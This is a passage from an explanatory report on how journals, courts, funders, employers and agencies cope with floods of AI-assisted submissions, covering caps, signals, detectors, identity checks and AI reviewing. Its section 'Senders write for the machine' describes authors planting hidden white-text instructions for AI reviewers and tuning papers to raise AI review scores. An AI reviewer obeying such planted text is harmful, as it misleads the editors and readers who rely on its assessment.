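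Lawford reports that TMLR introduced its cap in July 2026, after submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two. TMLR chose a more generous version of Shah's rule, which Shah warns can reward padding the author list. Under the same credit formula, a first author who added eight names to every paper could submit nine papers instead of two and earn 3.2 units of credit instead of 2.

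Padding author lists in this way would require eight people to use their entire annual allowance on somebody else's papers. If all nine were active researchers, they could have submitted 18 papers by working alone, so padding would reduce the journal's load. Padding becomes a problem when the extra names belong to people who would never have submitted anything. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require every author to have contributed substantially, and attempts to evade the quota, such as opening duplicate accounts, can lead to lifetime bans.

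ICLR's rule instead gives newcomers a reason to add qualified reviewers as coauthors. A newcomer with five papers may submit only one alone, but can submit all five if four have such a coauthor. The organisers acknowledge that reviewers could offer their names to papers they didn't work on, and ask people to report such offers. The 20-paper limit is partly meant to stop anyone from doing this on a large scale.

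ICML discourages authors from splitting one study into several papers, and it does so without a cap. For its 2026 conference, it required reviewers to treat an author's other submissions as prior work, so dividing a study into four similar papers made each one look less original. The rule doesn't penalize authors who have several distinct results, but reviewers still have to read the papers and notice the overlap.

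### Do caps penalise productive researchers?

Avasthi objects that arXiv's cap restricts people who have done nothing wrong, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Someone who uses AI well may also produce more than two sound papers a month. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, an author can lose half of the month's allowance to one moderator's doubtful decision.

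The laboratory can easily have a second author submit the third paper, but a person who works alone cannot. A student with six chapters needs three months to post them, and in a fast-moving field someone else may publish the same result first. Still, most authors will never reach the limit of 24 papers a year. The objection is stronger against JPART, where a researcher with four strong papers has to send one elsewhere or wait until the following year.

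Avasthi argues more convincingly that a remedy should target the people causing the trouble, if they are as few as arXiv suggests. JPART's rule partly does this by barring authors from submitting for the rest of the year after two desk rejections. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council went further in 2009. It limited researchers to one application in 12 months if, within two years, at least three of their proposals had failed early or ranked in the bottom half, and fewer than a quarter had succeeded. Applications fell, but the council had also stopped accepting uninvited resubmissions, so it is hard to tell how much the limit contributed.

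Such rules penalize some people who are merely unlucky. A researcher of average ability, whose proposals rank in the bottom half about 50 percent of the time, has a one in eight chance of ranking there three times in a row. Under JPART's rule, an author whose papers each face a 40 percent chance of desk rejection has a 16 percent chance of having the first two rejected that way. The risk is greater for people who try unusual ideas, because editors may find their work harder to judge.

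TMLR gives reviewers and editors twice the normal submission allowance, so a reviewer who writes alone may submit four papers a year. Each paper that goes to review needs at least three reviewers, so those four papers could require 12 reviews. A journal could tie the allowance more closely to the number of reviews someone completes, which would let productive authors submit more if they reviewed more. It would then have to guard against people writing careless reviews, perhaps with AI, to raise their allowance.

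### Removing deadlines

Some funders have reduced applications without capping them. The US National Science Foundation dropped the fixed deadlines for four geoscience programmes and let researchers apply at any time. Hand (2016) reported in *Science* that proposals fell 59 percent, from 804 in 2014 to 327 in roughly the first year of the new system.

A deadline gives researchers a reason to send whatever they have, because the next chance may be months away. Without one, they can wait until an idea is ready and drop it if it never is. The comparison covers only two consecutive years, and some researchers may have applied to other programmes or postponed their proposals. Even so, a fall this large suggests that the deadlines had been attracting many proposals that weren't urgent.

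Removing deadlines may reduce submissions less when AI can draft a proposal in an afternoon, since people have less reason to put off writing one. Journals generally accept papers year-round, and TMLR's submissions still tripled. Removing a conference's annual deadline could still spread out the work, so that reviewers don't have to read 60,000 papers in a few weeks.

### Signals of interest

A receiver can also leave submissions uncapped and limit how many a sender may mark as a priority. American medical graduates applying for specialist training often send dozens of applications, and a hospital can't easily tell which applicants would seriously consider coming. In the 2020–21 season, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) let each applicant send a signal of interest to five programmes.

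Hospitals took the signals seriously. Pletcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Otolaryngology Residency Program Preference Signaling Experience*, found that applicants received interview offers from 58 percent of the programmes they signalled and 14 percent of the others. Applicants also named the programme they would have signalled next, and 23 percent of those programmes offered them an interview. The 23 percent figure is the fairer baseline, because people are likely to signal programmes that suit them. The gap of 35 percentage points therefore probably reflects the signal more than fit, although applicants may have had closer ties to their first five choices.

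Signals help a programme decide which applications to read first, but they don't necessarily reduce the number it receives. As long as an application without a signal has a 14 percent chance, sending one more is usually worth a few minutes. Suppose 600 people each apply to 60 of 100 programmes, so that the average programme receives 360 applications. If everyone has five signals, 30 of those applications carry one, and if everyone has 30 signals, 180 do. Each signal is then less informative, but a programme can still fill its interviews from the applications with signals and ignore the rest.

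Starting in the 2022–23 season, orthopaedic surgery gave each applicant 30 signals. Programmes then interviewed few people who hadn't signalled them, and applicants began sending fewer applications. Giving applicants many signals thus works much like a cap, except that they can still apply to programmes they haven't signalled.

New economists have had a similar system since 2006, when the American Economic Association began letting each job candidate send two signals. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) found that a signal was associated with a higher chance of an interview. In a theoretical model, Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2013) showed that signals increase the number of matches and benefit applicants overall, but employers can gain or lose.

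Signals remain useful when applicants use AI because their value doesn't depend on effort. An applicant with five signals can use AI to write 60 letters that each describe a hospital as their first choice, but can't use it to get a sixth signal. The organiser still has to make sure that nobody gets a second set by registering twice.

Ordinary employers would find this harder to copy. Medicine and academic economics have central organisations that can issue signals and keep count, but a job-seeker's 57 applications may go to 57 different companies. A single employer can limit how many of its own openings a person applies for, but not how many applications that person sends elsewhere, and its limit doesn't help when thousands of people apply for one job each. A recruiting platform that serves many employers is better placed to issue signals. Those employers would still have to read the marked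 applications first, or applicants would have no reason to choose carefully.

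## Can detectors, identity checks or the institution's own AI sort the submissions?

Fees, caps and signals leave senders to decide which submissions are worth sending. A receiver can also sort submissions itself by checking whether AI wrote them, finding out who sent them, or using its own AI to judge their quality.

### What a detector's flag means

An AI detector can miss AI-written text or flag text that a person wrote (a false positive). False positives matter most when few people use AI, because nearly all submissions are then human-written and even a low error rate wrongly flags many of them.

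Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text will flag 95 AI-written papers and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of the papers it flags were written by humans. The table shows how this share changes with the detector's false-positive rate and the number of AI-written papers, assuming the detector still catches 95 percent of AI text.

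| Submissions written by AI | Flags that are wrong, at a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 51% | 9% |
| 10% | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| 40% | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |

The best detectors now have very low error rates. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It remained accurate even on very short passages and on text run through "humanizer" software, which is meant to disguise AI writing. It was also the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5 percent without missing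 much AI text.

Accuracy on general writing doesn't guarantee accuracy on specialised documents, as Stanford HAI found with court complaints. An institution can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by testing it on submissions received before ChatGPT. The detector that Shah and Levy used flagged one of 800 federal complaints filed before ChatGPT, so its true false-positive rate on these documents is probably below 0.7 percent. The test doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses, and the estimate may become less reliable if people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it.

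### Knowing that AI wrote something doesn't show whether it is good

Many receivers have little reason to ask whether AI wrote a submission, so even a perfect detector would be of limited use to them. By a rough calculation from the *Organization Science* figures, if the journal had rejected every paper with an AI score above 70 percent, it would have removed 10 percent of submissions and 3 percent of the papers that editors invited authors to revise. A threshold of 30 percent would have removed a quarter of submissions, but also 11 percent of the papers invited for revision.

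If authors didn't change their behavior, the stricter threshold would remove weak papers faster than good ones, which might appeal to an overworked editor. But once authors knew the rule, some would rewrite the AI's prose by hand, spending time without improving the research.

The link between AI use and quality can also change quickly. At curl, signs of AI in a bug report were a good reason for suspicion in mid-2025, but by spring 2026 a detector would have rejected the reports the project most needed. An institution that uses detector scores to decide what to read first would have to keep checking whether the scores still predict quality.

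Detectors make more sense where the institution requires human authorship, as *Clarkesworld* does, or where a wrong flag does little harm. A court has no such reason to use one, because a tenant with a valid claim is entitled to a decision even if AI drafted the complaint.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

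A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

The industry campaign had hired marketing companies to find supporters. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and said the people had agreed to take part. One used personal details from a data breach. Three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

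The names and addresses on these comments were therefore poor evidence that those people had written them. The FCC could have asked people to confirm their comments, but it would have needed contact details from another source, because a faker could supply an email address and confirm the comment from there. A stronger check would put off some genuine commenters, especially people who don't want to show identification to criticise a government plan.

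According to Schneier on Security (2021), the scheme came to light because it was relatively crude, and AI could produce comments that seem genuine in similar numbers. Varied wording would make fakes harder to spot, but the damage also depends on how the regulator uses comments. 8.5 million fakes can distort the result if the regulator counts comments as votes, but if it looks for arguments and evidence, a comment that repeats an earlier point adds nothing, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

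### Seven years of trademark checks

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has a longer record of trying to make applicants accountable. People who apply to register a trademark already in use must provide a specimen, such as a photograph of the product with its label. From about 2015, the office noticed a rapid increase in suspicious applications that used a picture of another company's product with a brand name digitally added. Many came from China. Beebe and Fromer (2020), in *Fake Trademark Specimens*, estimated that 67 percent of the 2017 applications from China that covered only clothing and claimed actual use had fraudulent specimens. They cite Josh Gerben, an American lawyer who suspected that Chinese government payments for trademarks caused the increase.

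In August 2019, the office began requiring foreign applicants to use a lawyer licensed in the United States. It added a requirement for online accounts later that year and one for identity checks in 2022. The figures below come from the Trademark Public Advisory Committee (2022), USPTO's *Trademark Public Advisory Committee (TPAC)* (2024) and USPTO's *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000* (2025). They count classes (categories of goods or services), and one application can cover several.

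| Year to September | Classes filed | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 674,000 | US lawyer for foreign applicants (August) |
| 2020 | 738,000 | Online account (late 2019) |
| 2021 | 943,928 | |
| 2022 | 787,795 | Identity check for applicants and lawyers (August) |
| 2023 | 737,018 | |
| 2024 | 767,138 | Identity check for lawyers' support staff (January) |
| 2025 | Over 824,000 | |

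The office expected lawyers, who risk professional discipline, to prevent false applications. China's share of applications fell at first but then recovered, and applications from China ended the 2020 fiscal year 34 percent higher than the year before. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit *USPTO Should Improve Controls over Examination of Trademark Filings* (2021) describes applicants who named lawyers without their consent or gave false American addresses.

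Real lawyers didn't seem to help much either, since examiners rejected specimens as altered or mocked up at similar rates whether or not the applicant had a lawyer. Five lawyers had filed 20 percent of the suspect applications but only 6 percent of all applications, so their applications were about four times as likely to be suspect as everyone else's. Because of the lawyer rule, the office had five names to investigate, but the office had no adequate procedure for investigating them.

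The identity checks can't explain much of the 17 percent fall in filings in 2022. They became compulsory less than two months before the fiscal year ended, although USPTO's *Safeguarding the trademark community against fraud with identity verification* explains that people could verify themselves voluntarily from January. Applications from mainland China fell 44 percent that year, which by a rough calculation accounts for about three-fifths of the total decline. Managing IP's *Data lays bare drop in Chinese trademark filings abroad* reported falls of 15 to 39 percent at four trademark offices, including China's own, so something had probably changed in China.

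The checks also didn't cover lawyers' support staff, who could use accounts their lawyer sponsored without proving their identity. USPTO's *Requiring Identity Verification for Attorney-Sponsored Accounts* (2023) describes one lawyer who sponsored more than 30 accounts for people they didn't supervise. Groups of foreign agents appeared to share many such accounts and used them to file thousands of applications that broke the rules.

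The USPTO closed this gap in January 2024. By that November, it was dealing with criminals who hijacked real lawyers' credentials. It suspended the accounts, blocked the credit cards and reviewed the applications.

Filings have grown again since then, but the total includes honest applicants, so the growth isn't evidence that the checks failed. To judge the checks, the office would need to compare the share of fraudulent applications before and after each change. Verified accounts are more clearly useful after the office discovers a fraud, because they help it find the same people's other filings. In one fiscal year, the USPTO removed more than 52,000 invalid applications and registrations, and in the following six months it issued 11 orders aimed at about 10,500 more.

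Identity checks would help a court or an employer much less, because most people who sue without a lawyer or apply for 57 jobs use their own names. The checks matter more to an institution that relies on caps or priority signals, which duplicate accounts would undermine.

### New rules for newcomers at arXiv

arXiv now requires newcomers to find someone who will vouch for them. Previously, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough for a first submission. Since January 21, 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish.

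A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but someone outside a university, or the first person in their department to work on a subject, has to persuade a stranger. Endorsement also shifts some of the screening to established authors, and a newcomer can use AI to send hundreds of them polite, well-informed requests. An endorser who has nothing to lose by agreeing may not look closely.

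The rule didn't stop submissions from growing to record levels later in the year. It might still have kept out many poor papers, but it doesn't limit prolific authors who already have an account.

arXiv's computer science section had taken a stricter approach to survey articles and position papers in October 2025. It stopped accepting them unless a journal or conference had already done so after peer review. The section was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and its announcement described most of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule saves moderators' time by relying on reviewers elsewhere, who are also short of it. A good survey can also lose much of its value while it waits, particularly in a field as fast-moving as AI.

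### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit AI output that they evidently haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to papers that don't exist qualify, as does a leftover note from a chatbot telling the author to fill in the real results. arXiv finds such papers with software and through complaints from readers.

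Checking whether cited papers exist avoids the main weakness of AI detectors, because an honest author is much less likely to cite a nonexistent paper than to write a sentence that resembles a chatbot's. It also penalizes carelessness without penalizing the use of AI.

The ban should deter people who mass-produce papers more than people who submit only one. If each careless paper has a 5 percent chance of leading to a ban, someone who submits 24 in a year, the most that arXiv's cap allows, has a 71 percent chance of being banned that year. Mass producers can lower the risk by having software check every reference, which would be an improvement, but a paper with accurate references can still add nothing to knowledge.

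For some people, the consequences last longer than a year, because arXiv may ask them to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have done so three times. Co-authors normally share responsibility, so a student could be suspended because a colleague added false references. That seems harsh, though it gives every co-author a reason to read the paper. arXiv makes exceptions for people listed as authors without their permission, and for collaborations with thousands of members, which it expects to identify and discipline the person responsible.

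### What happened when AI did the reading

In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, ran a pilot in which each paper got one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. People still made the decisions. Biswas and colleagues report that their system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites the pilot as an example of AI entering a conference's official process.

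People surveyed found the reviews useful, but the survey doesn't show whether AI could have chosen the papers to accept. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions.

In a randomised experiment at ICLR in 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested a more modest use of AI, having it comment on reviewers' drafts, for example by pointing out vague criticism. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 percent revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This improves reviews, but reviewers have to spend more time on each paper, so it can't help a conference that has too few reviewers.

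Finding real mistakes is harder than writing a useful review. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study, and some of the agents founded a journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so a flag was almost useless for telling whether the flaw was still there. The sample is tiny, but the result shows why a trial has to include sound papers as well as flawed ones, because a referee who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

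In blinded comparisons in the same experiment, the agents' studies were rated higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour but lower for novelty and significance. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a tool that only checks for errors would pass most AI-produced studies, and people would still have to decide which ones matter.

### AI-led interviews

The best evidence that AI can help a receiver comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

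AI-led interviews produced 12 percent more job offers. The number of people who started work rose 18 percent, and the number still there after 30 days rose 17 percent. Because the last two figures are so similar, the additional recruits must have stayed about as often as the others, which suggests the employer wasn't just lowering its standards. Transcripts showed that the AI interviewer drew out more information relevant to the job. When applicants had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

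These were high-volume customer service jobs, where interviews follow a fairly standard pattern and thousands of people do similar work. An interviewer hiring a head of research may need to pursue unexpected answers. A month is also a short time to judge a match.

The experiment still matters for other receivers, because an AI interviewer could hold live conversations with more people than those on a shortlist. But recruiters still had to evaluate each interview, so an employer that interviews ten times as many people will also need a quicker way to judge the transcripts. Applicants may also start using AI to answer the interviewer's questions, which would give the employer the same problem it had with letters.

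### Sorting in public agencies

AI is promising for consultations like the FCC's, because officials often need to know which arguments people made and can check a sample of the results. In 2025, the UK government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked its work and found that it identified nearly the same themes as they did. The government estimated that such tools could save about 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. These tools don't identify which respondents are real, so they would help the FCC summarise 22 million comments but not count how many real people supported the agency.

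The US trademark office has used simpler automation for years. Its auditors had found that examiners overlooked addresses belonging to post offices and mail-forwarding businesses, so the office built software to check for them. It also hired 93 examiners in the 2022 fiscal year alone. The average wait for a first decision fell from 8.3 months at the end of that year to 5.6 months in 2025, even though filings rose 7.4 percent in the last year of that period. The backlog of unexamined classes shrank by more than 90,000 that same year.

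This is a rare case of a receiver catching up while submissions grow. The office's figures don't show how much of the gain came from software and how much from hiring. Applicants' fees pay for both, whereas a volunteer-run archive can't recruit in the same way.

### Senders write for the machine

When an institution uses AI to assess submissions, senders can practise getting past it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that public manuscripts have contained hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers. An author can put these in white text that a person won't notice but a chatbot will read. A receiver can search for such text, and an author who gets caught has no innocent explanation.

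Ordinary revision is harder to deal with. In controlled studies, authors or their AI tools could raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the scientific evidence, and could get a better assessment by using its feedback repeatedly. Suppose a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of passing an AI screen. If the author can privately test ten versions, each with an independent 10 percent chance, at least one will pass 65 percent of the time. A screen that does well in a trial, when nobody has practised against it, can therefore do much worse in use.

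Some of these revisions make a paper clearer, which also helps human readers. As the survey notes, a higher score for the same science is not enough to distinguish clearer writing from manipulation. The survey also finds much less direct evidence of how authors adapt after a conference introduces a defence, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

People adapt to human assessors too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General looked at 140 trademark applications that examiners had first refused over a suspicious specimen and later approved. In 41 of them (29 percent), the new evidence also appeared altered or mocked up. Some applicants had evidently learned from the refusal what to fix in the picture. The auditors chose the applications deliberately, so the 29 percent isn't an estimate for the whole office.

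### Does the arms race favour the sender?

Schneier and Sanders call these contests arms races because both sides use the same technology against each other. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, they argue that AI on the receiving side will never win outright, and that nobody can switch the technology off because capable models run on a laptop. They accept people using AI to improve a letter to a politician, since it gives everyone help similar to what wealthy people have always been able to hire. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters in the names of different citizens. They recommend that institutions adopt AI that helps them cope while limiting such abuse.

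Their distinction is sound, but an honest surge can overwhelm a recipient as easily as a fraudulent one. If every letter came from a real constituent with a real concern, a politician's office would still have to find time to read them all.

The case for optimism is that AI makes papers cheaper to assess as well as to write. Even if a thorough AI check cost $10 per paper, arXiv could have checked all 40,363 submissions in September 2026 for about $400,000. That is a lot for a non-profit archive but far less than 40,000 expert reviews would cost. However, the checks would reduce assessors' workload only if they saved more human work than the extra submissions added.

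Whether AI can sort the submissions depends largely on what it checks. If software runs a program that is supposed to crash curl, or verifies a proof in Lean, a sender can pass only with a real flaw or a valid proof. Senders can adapt to such tests only by doing better work, so the receiver has no reason to keep the tests secret or change them. But when AI scores how convincing a paper sounds, senders can improve the score without improving the paper, and the receiver has to keep replacing the test. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that these scoring tools have a short useful life, and that arXiv's difficulty is the work of testing and installing them.

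Schneier and Sanders are therefore most likely to be right about stories, cover letters and many empirical papers, where readers have no decisive test. Receivers of code and formal mathematics can gain a lasting advantage, but someone still has to decide whether a correct result is worth having.

### Decisions that need a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts when institutions can let software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, but they can then generally ask for a human to step in. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to an employer that rejects everyone below an AI-generated score, even if a manager approves each rejection.

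The EU's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants or help judges apply the law as high-risk. Its preamble states that a human must make the final decision in a court case. American agencies have more freedom to use software to sort public comments, but they still have to consider the relevant ones and respond to significant points.

Requiring a person to approve an AI's recommendations doesn't ensure that the person reviews them. A clerk who has to approve 500 in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably accept nearly all of them. An institution with too few people can assign them to the decisions where the AI's mistakes would do the most harm. In a court, the most harmful mistake is usually wrongly refusing to accept someone's claim, so a person should review every refusal. At a trademark office, a wrong approval also matters, because it can stop an honest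 business from using the name.
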